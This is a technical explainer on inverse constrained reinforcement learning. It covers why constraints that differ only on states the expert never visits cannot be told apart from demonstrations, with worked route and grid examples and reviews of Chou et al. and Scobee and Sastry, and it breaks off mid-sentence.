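# Constraints That Differ Only on States the Expert Never Visits: An Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

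## How constraints are learned from safe behaviour, and why some cannot be told apart

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), sometimes called inverse constraint learning, is a family of methods for inferring the rules an agent obeys from recordings of it behaving safely. Researchers call this agent the expert, whether it is a person or a machine, and each recording a demonstration. The inferred rule, called a constraint, either forbids some states or actions outright or limits the cost an agent may accumulate on average. Engineers can then impose the constraint on another agent with its own task, such as a robot or a self-driving car.

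The methods exist because people follow many rules that nobody has written down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend who makes toast in someone else's kitchen and, without being told, does not smash the plates. Drivers slow down in heavy traffic and leave more room behind a truck. Listing such rules by hand is slow, and whoever lists them will forget some.

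A recording shows only where the expert went. If a driver never uses a certain street, the street may be closed to traffic or merely slow. A constraint that forbids the street and one that permits it fit the recording equally well, and the difference matters only when another agent has a reason to use that street. More recordings of the same kind do not always show which constraint is correct.

ICRL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the learner infers the expert's goal. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace IRL to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objective a given control law optimises, and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who extended the question to reinforcement learning in 2000. IRL is known to be ambiguous. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so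 it fits any recording. ICRL usually removes the ambiguity about the reward by assuming that the learner already knows it, but the constraint remains ambiguous.

### Decision processes, costs and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent following a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states it visits and actions it takes. A demonstration is one recorded trajectory of the expert. Later rewards usually count less than earlier ones, so a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Reinforcement learning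 searches, mostly by trial and error, for a policy with the largest expected total of discounted rewards.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$, which is never negative, and a budget $\epsilon$. The agent now solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

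If $\epsilon = 0$, the constraint is hard. Costs cannot cancel out, so the agent must never enter a state-action pair with any cost. If $\epsilon > 0$, the constraint is soft, and the agent may sometimes take an action with a very high cost as long as the average stays within the budget.

A constraint can be a physical limit as well as a prohibition. Scobee and Sastry imagine a generic model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, the law might limit speed to 100 km/h and the engine might limit acceleration to 4 m/s². The legal and physical limits look alike in the recordings because the driver never exceeds either.

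To see what recordings can reveal about cost, it helps to rewrite the expected cost. The occupancy measure of a policy gives the expected number of visits to each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. When states and actions are finite in number, the expected cost is then

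$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a) = \langle \mu_\pi, c \rangle ,$$

an inner product: multiply the frequency of each pair by its cost, and add up. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use this form. Other authors multiply the occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries sum to one, which changes nothing below.

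### Cost where the expert never goes

The support of the expert's policy is the set of state-action pairs that the expert visits with positive probability. Take the true cost $c$ and alter it by any function $h$ that is zero on the support. The expert's expected cost under the altered function is

$$\langle \mu_E, c + h \rangle = \langle \mu_E, c \rangle + \sum_{s,a} \mu_E(s,a)\, h(s,a) = \langle \mu_E, c \rangle .$$

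Every term of the sum is zero, because $h$ is zero on the support of $\mu_E$ and $\mu_E$ is zero everywhere else. Even an observer who knew the expert's occupancy measure exactly, from unlimited recordings, would compute the same expected cost for both functions.

The alteration can still change which *other* policies are permissible. If $h$ only adds cost, some policies no longer fit within the budget, but the expert's still does, and no new policy becomes permissible. If the expert earned the most reward among the permissible policies before, it still does, so the stricter constraint explains its behaviour just as well. If $h$ removes cost, a policy that earns more than the expert's may become permissible, and the expert's choice would then look like a mistake.

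The constraint that forbids everything outside the support therefore always remains a candidate. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues mention it in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) as the extreme case of a problem that is ill-defined to begin with. A great many other constraints may lie between this extreme and the loosest constraint that still explains the behaviour. Kim and colleagues observe in passing that it is unclear how to break ties among constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits.

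In practice the learner has only a finite set of recordings, so a pair in the support may be missing from them by chance. More recordings will eventually include such a pair, but they will never include one outside the support.

### An example with four routes

In a small example, an agent must get from a start to a goal by one of four routes, A, B, C or D, which earn rewards of 10, 9, 5 and 5. The true constraint forbids A and D. A learner has ten demonstrations, and the expert takes B in all of them.

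The expert makes only one choice, so its recorded occupancy measure is a list of four numbers, $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ for routes A, B, C and D. A forbidden route has a cost of 1 and a permitted route has a cost of 0. The true constraint forbids A and D, so it is $(1, 0, 0, 1)$. A different constraint that forbids A and C is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$. Both have an inner product of zero with the expert's occupancy measure, as does any other cost that assigns 0 to B.

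The constraint must permit B and may or may not forbid each of the other three routes, so there are eight candidates, from the empty constraint to {A, C, D}. The number the learner can rule out depends on the information it has besides the ten demonstrations.

### Safe demonstrations alone

If the learner has demonstrations known to be safe but no information about the expert's goal, it cannot rule out any constraint that permits those demonstrations. The expert may have taken route B because it was the only permitted route, or because it preferred that route.

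Lindner and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2023. They considered several experts with different, unknown rewards and one shared constraint. A mixture of the demonstrated policies follows one policy some of the time and another the rest of the time, and it is safe on average because each of its parts is. They showed that for any policy outside the set of mixtures, there is some choice of rewards and constraints under which all the experts behave optimally and the policy is unsafe. In the example, the only mixture is B itself, so we cannot infer from the demonstrations that C is safe, although it is.

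This worst-case result shows that no method can certify C from these data, but it does not show how likely C is to be dangerous. A learner that has to act in the meantime must either make a further assumption or stick to what the experts did.

### A known reward and an optimal expert

If the expert always takes the best permitted route, we can infer from the rewards that route A is forbidden. A earns 10, but the expert chose a route that earns 9.

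Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) built a method on this inference in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They worked in control theory, where one minimises a cost such as path length instead of maximising a reward. They sampled trajectories that had a lower cost than the demonstration and were compatible with everything already known about the system, including its dynamics. Each such trajectory must break the unknown constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have done better to take it. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the inference in almost the same terms for Markov decision processes. An action that would yield more reward than the expert's must violate the constraint, or the expert's policy would not be optimal.

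Routes C and D score 5 points each, so an optimal expert avoids them whether or not they are forbidden. That leaves four tied candidates: {A}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {A, C, D}. More demonstrations by the same expert would not break the tie, because the expert would take B every time.

A year before that comparison, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) had used the distinction to formally classify state-action pairs in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The classification is based on the reward advantage of an action, which is the extra reward from taking the action once and then following the expert, rather than following the expert throughout.

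| Class of state-action pair | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-consistent | The expert takes the action | B |
| Constraint-violating | The expert avoids it although its advantage is positive | A (advantage +1) |
| Non-critical | The expert avoids it and its advantage is zero or negative | C and D (advantage −4) |

In their definition, a non-critical action has a cost no higher than that of the expert's own action. This is a convention that comes from seeking the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. It can fail, as it does for D, which the true constraint forbids but the classification treats exactly like C. Their informal illustration counts an unused route as a violation even if its reward only equals the expert's, whereas the lemma requires a strictly higher reward. The lemma is the safer guide, since an expert with two equally good routes may choose one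 out of habit.

The usual ICRL procedure has the same limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* as alternating between two steps. The learner computes the best policy under its current constraint, which is initially empty, and then compares the result with the demonstrations. Where its path departs from the expert's, it forbids the region the expert did not enter. It repeats these steps until it reproduces the expert's behaviour. On the four routes, a learner that optimises perfectly would first choose A and forbid it because the expert does not take it. It would then choose B, match the expert, and stop. It never chooses C or D, so it ends with {A} and treats the unsafe D as permitted.

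Baert and colleagues describe an advantage of ICRL over IRL: among states the expert never visits, it distinguishes forbidden ones from merely unrewarding ones. This is true of a state that would have given more reward than the expert's choice. But if a state is both forbidden and unrewarding, as D is, a known reward and an optimal expert give no basis for telling whether it is forbidden.

Even the conclusion about A depends on how good the expert is. Chou and colleagues allow for an expert whose cost exceeds the optimum by up to a factor of $1+\delta$. A lower-cost trajectory is then certain to be unsafe only if its cost is below the expert's cost divided by $1+\delta$. Otherwise, it may be a safe improvement that the expert missed. The gap between A and B is one point in ten, so an expert who can misjudge a route by a point might have overlooked A, and all eight candidates would then be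 tied again. Many control-theoretic methods assume only that the expert is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to its trajectory would improve it. The inference then applies only to nearby alternatives.

The objective also matters, because a demonstration gives evidence of a constraint only where the expert passes up a path that would score better on the objective. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* notes that when the objective is to minimise path length, no alternative to a straight stretch is shorter, so that stretch gives no evidence about what lies on either side of it. Objectives of this kind are still common. For example, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) minimises the sum of squared distances between successive states, which also favours short paths, with evenly spaced states.

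### The maximum entropy model

Real experts are not perfect optimisers, and most ICRL methods replace perfect optimality with a probability. The maximum entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced to IRL in 2008 and Scobee and Sastry adapted to constraints in 2019, makes a permitted trajectory exponentially more probable the more reward it earns. For a candidate constraint $C$ and a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$,

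$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } C \text{ permits } \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau' \text{ permitted by } C} e^{R(\tau')} .$$

The partition function $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities of the permitted trajectories add up to one. This form of the model applies to deterministic environments. For environments with random transitions, later papers, including one by Baert and colleagues, use a variant called causal entropy.

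The learner looks for the constraint that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. For $N$ independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of the terms $e^{R(\tau)}$ divided by $Z(C)^N$. The numerator is the same for every constraint that permits the demonstrations, so among these constraints the likelihood depends only on $Z(C)$, and a smaller $Z(C)$ gives a higher likelihood. Forbidding an unvisited trajectory removes a positive term from $Z(C)$, so it always raises the likelihood, whether or not the trajectory is dangerous.

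With four routes and nothing forbidden, the probability of B is $e^9/(e^{10}+e^9+e^5+e^5)$, or 0.266. Forbidding A removes the largest term from the denominator and raises the probability to 0.965. The full list follows.

| Forbidden routes | Likelihood per demonstration | Likelihood of ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 0.0000018 |
| {C} | 0.268 | 0.0000019 |
| {D} | 0.268 | 0.0000019 |
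| {C, D} | 0.269 | 0.0000020 |
| {A} | 0.965 | 0.698 |
| {A, C} | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| {A, D} (the true constraint) | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| {A, C, D} | 1 | 1 |

Ten demonstrations are about 390,000 times more probable if A is forbidden than if nothing is, which is overwhelming evidence that A is forbidden. Forbidding C and D as well raises the demonstrations' probability by a further factor of only 1.4. Despite this weak evidence about C and D, a method that picks the constraint under which the demonstrations are most probable will choose {A, C, D}, which forbids everything the expert did not do.

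Kim and colleagues describe the same tendency in methods that train a policy with a bonus for randomness. Such a policy has some probability of visiting every reachable state, which favours constraints that forbid every state the expert did not visit. Liu and colleagues call this kind of constraint the trivial solution, and most methods add a term to the likelihood to prevent it, often one that favours small constraints. The model has been widely used since 2019, first on small grids and then with neural networks in continuous spaces. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) applies it to groups of experts with different preferences, to separate those preferences from the constraints that all the groups share.

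{A, C} and {A, D} have exactly the same likelihood because C and D earn the same reward and contribute equal terms to $Z(C)$. If C earned 6 instead of 5, the wrong constraint, {A, C}, would have a likelihood of 0.982 per demonstration, against 0.953 for the true constraint, {A, D}. The likelihood increases most when the unvisited route with the highest reward is forbidden, whether or not that route is dangerous.

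If the expert behaves as the model describes, it will occasionally take a permitted route that is worse than B, and this can break the tie. Under the true constraint it takes C with probability $e^5/(e^9+e^5)$, about once in 56 demonstrations. A single such trip reduces the likelihood of both {A, C} and {A, C, D} to zero, since neither permits C. The true constraint then has a higher likelihood than {A}, the only other remaining candidate that forbids A, and it keeps this lead because the expert never takes D. For an expert of this kind the constraint is therefore identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it uniquely. C lies in the support and is missing from the ten recordings by chance, as it would be in 83 percent of samples of that size. Seeing C at least once with 95 percent probability takes about 165 demonstrations.

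That remedy depends on an accurate model of the expert's errors. Scobee and Sastry's formula multiplies the reward by a parameter $\beta$, which expresses how closely the expert optimises and was set to 1 in the numbers above. At $\beta = 2$, the expert would take C about once in 3,000 demonstrations. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the expert becomes a perfect optimiser that never takes C, and the tie becomes permanent. A larger gap in reward also makes C rarer. If C earned 10 points less than B instead of 4, the expert would take it about once in 22,000 demonstrations even at $\beta = 1$. It therefore takes the most demonstrations to determine whether a route is forbidden when that route had the lowest reward while the expert was being recorded.

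### When the reward changes

A task here means a reward that an agent pursues in an environment. In the original task, a wrong guess about C or D does no harm because neither is worth taking. But learners often carry a constraint from one task to another. Suppose a new task makes C and D worth 12 points each, while A and B stay at 10 and 9 and the true constraint stays the same. A reward-maximising agent behaves as follows under each of the four remaining candidates.

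| Constraint that the agent obeys | Route it takes | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | C or D, with nothing to choose between them | 12 | Unsafe whenever it takes D |
| {A, C} | D | 12 | Unsafe |
| {A, D} (the true constraint) | C | 12 | Safe |
| {A, C, D} | B | 9 | Safe, at a loss of 3 points |

A constraint is over-restrictive if it forbids safe behaviour and under-restrictive if it permits unsafe behaviour. {A, C, D} is over-restrictive, {A} is under-restrictive, and {A, C} is both, although it has the same likelihood as the true constraint. Many papers describe constraints as "conservative", but the word's meaning varies. Lindner and colleagues use it for an estimated set of *safe* policies that may be too small, which errs towards forbidding safe behaviour. Chou and colleagues use it for a set of *unsafe* states that may be too small, which errs towards permitting unsafe behaviour.

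Both errors are still a concern. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe agents that avoid every state and action missing from the demonstrations, and agents that pass through possibly unsafe states because the expected reward there is high. They attribute these errors partly to judging a trajectory as a whole. The agent becomes over-restrictive if a single unfamiliar step is enough to make a trajectory count as unsafe. If the safety estimate for an unfamiliar step is close to one half, a large reward can outweigh the doubt.

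Which error is worse depends on how harmful D is. Losing three points to avoid D is a small loss if D means a collision, but a large one if D means a scratched bumper. The ten demonstrations don't show how harmful D is, and the likelihood doesn't include it.

A test in the original task would not expose the problem either, because an agent that optimises perfectly takes B under all four candidates, earns 9 points, and commits no violation. Yue and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that most ICRL work evaluates a learned constraint in the environment where it was learned, even though a key reason for learning constraints is to reuse them elsewhere. A constraint can score perfectly in such a test and still lead the agent to take D as soon as the reward changes.

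A learner needs information from outside these demonstrations to separate the four candidates, and gathering it can be dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes the existing methods as of October 2026. Methods from control theory infer constraints from the optimality of the demonstrations and need few of them, but they typically require known equations of motion and a constraint of known form. ICRL methods require neither, but they need extra data about behaviour away from the expert's path. Some collect these data by letting the learner explore, during which it may violate the constraint it is trying to learn. Others use stored recordings of policies that may already have violated it.

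## Counting the constraints that fit: the grid experiment of Chou, Berenson and Ozay

Chou and colleagues published their control-theoretic method in 2018, along with an unusually direct measurement of the ambiguity. They used a grid small enough to enumerate every possible constraint and counted how many still fit the data after each demonstration.

### From one safe path to many unsafe ones

The learner starts with one or more demonstrations, the cost function the expert was minimising, a model of how the system moves, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal of each task. Any feasible trajectory that has a lower cost than an optimal demonstration must break the unknown constraint, so a single safe demonstration yields many unsafe trajectories without anyone having to carry them out.

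To find these trajectories, Chou and colleagues used hit-and-run sampling. They treated a whole trajectory as one point in a space with one coordinate for every number in the trajectory. The sampler starts at the demonstration and picks a random direction. It computes how far it can move that way before the trajectory's cost reaches that of the demonstration or the trajectory breaks a known limit, jumps to a random point within that range, and repeats. After enough jumps, the samples spread evenly over the set of lower-cost trajectories. For a simple robot that moves freely in the plane, drawing 300,000 samples took 11.5 minutes on a 2017 laptop. For a car-like robot with a limited turning rate, 10,000 samples took two hours.

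If a trajectory does better than the demonstration on the expert's objective, at least one of its states must be forbidden, but we can't tell which one. If it crosses five cells of unknown status, finding it rules out only the constraints that permit all five, which is one candidate in 32. Chou and colleagues therefore resampled short sections of a demonstration and kept the rest fixed. When only one state differs from the demonstration, that state must be the forbidden one, which rules out half of the candidates. This works when improving a section always improves the whole trajectory, as it does when the objective is a sum over steps.

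The last step is an integer program, which is a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of equations and inequalities. The learner divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ a label $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. The labels must satisfy

$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration } j} O(z) = 0 \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper trajectory } k} O(z) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } k .$$

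On the four routes, the conditions are $O(B) = 0$ and $O(A) \ge 1$. C and D appear in neither condition, so the same four candidates remain.

### The count on a 5 × 5 grid

In the counting experiment, an agent must take the shortest path from a start to a goal on a grid of 25 cells while avoiding a U-shaped unsafe set. It can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells. Before the first demonstration, any cell could be safe or forbidden, so there are $2^{25}$ candidate unsafe sets, or about 33.6 million. The grid is small enough that Chou, Berenson and Ozay could list every path shorter than the demonstrated one instead of sampling.

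| Demonstrations | Candidates left, using safe data alone | Candidates left, using inferred unsafe paths as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The middle column depends only on how many cells the expert has visited, because each newly visited cell must be safe and so halves the count. The first demonstration covers seven cells, and the next three add six, two and two. Eight cells remain unvisited, which leaves $2^8 = 256$ candidates. The inferred unsafe paths reduce these to three. After the second demonstration, both columns shrink by a factor of four at each step, which two newly visited safe cells would cause by themselves, so the unsafe paths contribute no further reduction.

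The layout below fits these counts. A dot marks a safe cell the expert visited, a # marks a cell that all three remaining candidates forbid, and a ? marks a cell they disagree on.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  .  #  .
.  #  ?  #  .
.  #  ?  #  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

The upper question mark is the centre of the grid and the lower one is the base of the U. One candidate forbids only the centre, another forbids only the base, and the true constraint forbids both. A path from below the U, through both cells and into the opening at the top, would be 3 units long, while the shortest path around the outside is 7.24 units. Since the expert takes the longer path, at least one of the two cells must be forbidden.

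No demonstration can show which one. The base by itself offers no shortcut, because the path through it from one side to the other is 2.83 units long and the path straight underneath is 2. The centre touches only one safe cell, the opening above it, so an agent that enters the centre without crossing another forbidden cell has to leave the way it came. An expert who minimises path length therefore avoids each of these cells whether or not it is forbidden, just as the expert on the four routes avoids C and D. Chou and colleagues conclude that no choice of start and goal gives a shorter path that crosses only one of the two uncertain cells.

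### What the learner can prove unsafe

Chou and colleagues also proved a general limit, which they call a learnability theorem. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the true unsafe set and $\partial\mathcal{A}$ its boundary, and suppose that the system moves by at most $\Delta x$ in one time step. Every state that the learner can prove unsafe then lies in the outer shell

$$\{\, x \in \mathcal{A} \;:\; \text{distance from } x \text{ to } \partial\mathcal{A} \,\le\, \Delta x \,\} .$$

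The proof starts from the fact that any trajectory with a lower cost than the expert's must contain a forbidden state. The learner can identify that state only if it knows that all the others on the trajectory are safe, so the states just before and after it must be safe. The system got from a safe state to the forbidden one in a single step, so the forbidden state is at most $\Delta x$ inside the set. Reaching a deeper state takes at least two forbidden states in a row, and the learner cannot tell whether both are forbidden or only one. In continuous time the steps become infinitely short, and the shell shrinks to the boundary.

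The theorem sets an upper limit, and the learner often proves much less. Both undecided cells on the small grid lie within one step of the boundary. In a larger test with another U-shaped set, the learner could not prove anything about the parts of the shell along long straight edges, because a straight stretch of path has no shorter alternative. If the dynamics leave a system only one way to reach its goal in the time allowed, there is no alternative trajectory, so the demonstration gives no evidence about what is forbidden.

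### When a tie is harmless

A learner often does not need to know which states in the interior of an unsafe set are unsafe. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, a longer journal version of the work, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) proved that every unsafe trajectory with a safe start and a safe goal passes through the set's outer shell, which is as thick as the agent's longest step. If the learner forbids the whole shell, no permitted path reaches the interior, however the learner labels it. This holds for every reward, so the ambiguity stays harmless when the task changes.

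The interior's label can be ignored as long as the new agent moves like the old one. Suppose the learner inferred a shell 0.5 units thick from a robot that moves at most 0.5 units per step. A robot that moves 1 unit per step could jump over the shell and land in the interior, where the label matters. The label also matters for an agent that starts inside the unsafe set.

A tie within the shell is more dangerous, since an agent can step into the disputed state directly from a safe one. On the small grid, the three candidates still lead to the same shortest paths between safe cells, so the tie is harmless as long as agents minimise path length and don't need to enter the disputed cells. But if someone sends a robot to fetch an object from the centre, the candidate that forbids only the base lets it enter through the opening, and the robot breaks the true constraint. Route D poses the same danger,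 because the agent can choose it at the start and only its low reward kept the expert away.

### Two ways to choose among the remaining candidates

A learner can avoid choosing among the consistent candidates by marking as unsafe only what all of them forbid. Chou and colleagues call this the learned guaranteed unsafe set. Listing all the candidates would take too long on a large grid, so they test one cell at a time. They label the cell safe and check whether the integer program still has a solution. If it has none, every consistent candidate forbids that cell. On the small grid this set contains six of the U's eight cells, and on the four routes it contains only A.

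Chou and colleagues proved in the journal version that, for a system that moves in discrete steps, every cell in the guaranteed set is truly unsafe if no grid cell straddles the edge of the unsafe region. For continuous motion, the proof also requires at least one recorded point in every cell that a trajectory crosses. Without these conditions, they guarantee only that the learned set lies within an enlarged version of the true unsafe set. In a test with the car-like robot, the enlargement was 8.2 units in an area about 8 units across, which is too large to be useful. The actual errors were much smaller, with a few safe cells near the obstacle wrongly marked as unsafe.

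However, the guaranteed set is too permissive as a constraint for another agent to obey. On the four routes it permits D. On the small grid it permits both the centre and the base, because neither cell is forbidden by all three candidates. An agent that obeys it would take the 3-unit path through both cells, although all three candidates forbid that path. The data prove that at least one of the two cells is unsafe, but a list of individually proven cells cannot record this. A planner could keep the inequality $O(\text{centre}) + O(\text{base}) \ge 1$ alongside the list and reject any path that crosses both cells. It could also treat every undecided cell as forbidden, but on a grid with no further assumptions that means forbidding every cell the expert did not visit.

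The alternative is to add a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which constraints are more plausible. Chou and colleagues used smoothness. Their program looks for the consistent labelling with the smallest sum of squared differences between neighbouring cells, which favours compact blocks over scattered cells. On the small grid, this sum is the number of pairs of cells that share an edge and have different labels. The full U has 14 such pairs and the other two candidates have 16 each, so smoothness selects the true constraint. The program also recovered the unsafe set without error in the larger U-shaped test using this prior.

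Smoothness helps only if dangers come in compact blocks. Suppose the four routes run side by side in the order D, A, B, C. Forbidding A and D creates one boundary between forbidden and permitted routes, fewer than any other consistent candidate, so the learner picks the true constraint. If the order is A, B, C, D and the demonstrations are the same, forbidding A alone creates the fewest boundaries, so the learner wrongly permits D. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that solutions chosen with a prior lose the guarantee, although they found that priors improved the results.

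Knowing the shape of the constraint is a stronger prior. In the journal version, Chou and colleagues repeated the larger U-shaped test, assuming that the unsafe set was a union of three rectangles. Six of the original eleven demonstrations were enough to recover it exactly. The learner could also prove cells deep in the interior unsafe, because every arrangement of three rectangles that fitted the data covered them. In another test, from 2018, the constraint was a limit on the steepness of slopes a robot may drive on, and the learner worked with slopes instead of locations. One demonstration was enough to find the limit exactly. A rule about slope applies everywhere on the map, so a path across one hillside gives information about hillsides the robot never visited. These extra conclusions are justified only if the true rule has the assumed form.

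### A human driver, and the assumptions behind the method

Chou and colleagues also tested the method on people, who do not drive optimally. In a driving simulator, participants steered a car around a box and between trees, with the time taken as the cost. The researchers assumed that a trajectory taking less than 90 percent of the demonstrated time was certainly unsafe. Between 90 and 100 percent, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell linearly from one to zero, so it was one half at 95 percent. They replaced the labels of 0 and 1 with probabilities, and required the probabilities along each suspect trajectory to add up to at least that trajectory's probability of being unsafe. The method approximately located the obstacles, but its error was the highest of all the experiments. The researchers had expected this because some of the assumed labels were bound to be wrong.

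The method therefore assumes that the learner knows the cost and the dynamics, and that the expert comes within a known margin of the best possible cost. It also needs a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. Later work has relaxed each of these assumptions, usually by introducing another.

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), by the same three authors, first replaced the grid cells with a known family of shapes and no longer required the equations of motion in explicit form. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) then replaced the sampling with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally optimal trajectory normally satisfies. The expert therefore no longer has to come close to the best possible cost, and the learner can be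 unsure of what the cost is. In their *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, from the same year, the learner keeps a belief over all the consistent constraints instead of choosing one.

The original rule is still in use. In *DEMONSTRATE*, Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied it to a robot arm that follows instructions in ordinary language. They first estimated the cost function, rather than assuming it was known, from demonstrations in which the unsafe region did not affect the best path. They then collected demonstrations in which it did, simulated random control inputs, and treated every lower-cost result as unsafe. Estimating the cost function and the constraint together would have been ambiguous, since a detour can reflect either one. This method requires two sets of demonstrations, which they call cumbersome.

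Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, removed the need for a model of the system. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning and kept the trajectories that earned more reward than the expert's. For each state on these trajectories, they measured the average distance to the nearest demonstrated states and marked the state as unsafe if that distance exceeded a threshold. The user has to choose the threshold, and at zero, nearly every state the expert did not visit counts as unsafe. Peng and Billard acknowledge that such a parameter is generally unavoidable because infinitely many constraints fit the data. The policy also has to pass through states that may be unsafe to produce the trajectories, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so on a real robot. In October 2026,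 Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that learns unknown constraints without unsafe data.

Other researchers have kept the inference and improved the choice of tasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses a statistical model that estimates the constraint at every point and how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm finds the most uncertain point on a plausible boundary, then requests a demonstration with a start and goal that should make the expert's path touch the boundary there. In simulation and on a robot arm, this recovered constraints more accurately than random starts and goals did. A learner on the 5 × 5 grid could use the same idea to narrow 33.6 million candidates to three, but no further, because the expert's paths are the same under all three constraints for every start and goal among the safe cells.

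## Choosing the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour: Scobee and Sastry

Chou and colleagues let a user rank the remaining candidates with a prior such as smoothness, but Scobee and Sastry objected in 2019 that the method doesn't show which prior to use. They proposed ranking constraints by how probable each one makes the expert's behaviour under the maximum entropy model. As the four routes showed, this ranking alone favours forbidding everything the expert did not do, so a large part of their method is deciding when to stop adding constraints.

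### Forbidding what an unconstrained agent would have done

If all constraints are equally plausible beforehand, the most probable one is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Let $p(C)$ be the probability that an agent unaware of constraint $C$ would violate it. Imposing $C$ removes exactly that share of the partition function, so for $N$ demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ that all respect $C$,

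$$Z(C) = Z(\varnothing)\,\big(1 - p(C)\big), \qquad P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \varnothing)}{\big(1 - p(C)\big)^{N}} .$$

The best constraint is therefore the one with the largest $p(C)$ that no demonstration violates. It forbids what an unconstrained agent would most often do and the expert never did. On the four routes, an unconstrained agent takes A 72.4 percent of the time, so forbidding A makes each trip along B 3.6 times as probable. The demonstrations must be free of violations, because a single trajectory that breaks a constraint rules that constraint out.

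Adding to a constraint can never reduce $p(C)$, so if the candidates are unlimited, forbidding every unrecorded state-action pair scores best. The only new thing an agent can do under that constraint is switch from one recorded path to another where they cross.

Scobee and Sastry considered several ways to avoid this result. Someone who knows the system could supply a short list of plausible constraints. Penalizing larger constraints would also work, but the number of combinations to compare doubles with every extra state, action or feature. Scobee and Sastry chose to build the constraint one small piece at a time.

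### Greedy selection

Scobee and Sastry call each piece a minimal constraint. It forbids a single state, a single action in every state, or a single feature. A feature is a property that some state-action pairs have, such as crossing grass. If a piece leaves a state with no permitted action, the learner also forbids every action that leads to that state, and repeats this until nothing changes.

1. Compute how an agent would behave under the current constraint, which is empty at first.
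2. For every piece that no demonstration violates, compute the probability that a trajectory would violate it at least once.
3. Select the piece with the highest probability.
4. If it improves the fit by more than a threshold, add it and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

In step 2, the learner has to count trajectories rather than visits. The standard maximum entropy algorithm computes the expected number of visits, so a state where the agent stays for ten steps would count ten times. Scobee and Sastry's version tracks how much of the probability at each state belongs to trajectories that already have the feature, and adds only the probability from trajectories that don't yet have it.

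Choosing pieces to cover as much probability as possible is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, which is too hard to solve exactly at scale. A greedy choice of $i$ pieces is guaranteed to cover at least a fraction $1 - \big(\tfrac{i-1}{i}\big)^i$ of what the best $i$ pieces could cover. This fraction is 75 percent for two pieces and 70 percent for three, and it falls towards 63 percent as the number of pieces grows. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the chosen pieces form the true constraint. On the four routes, {A, C} is the wrong constraint even though it covers as much probability as any two routes can without forbidding B.

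To decide when to stop, the learner measures the fit by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

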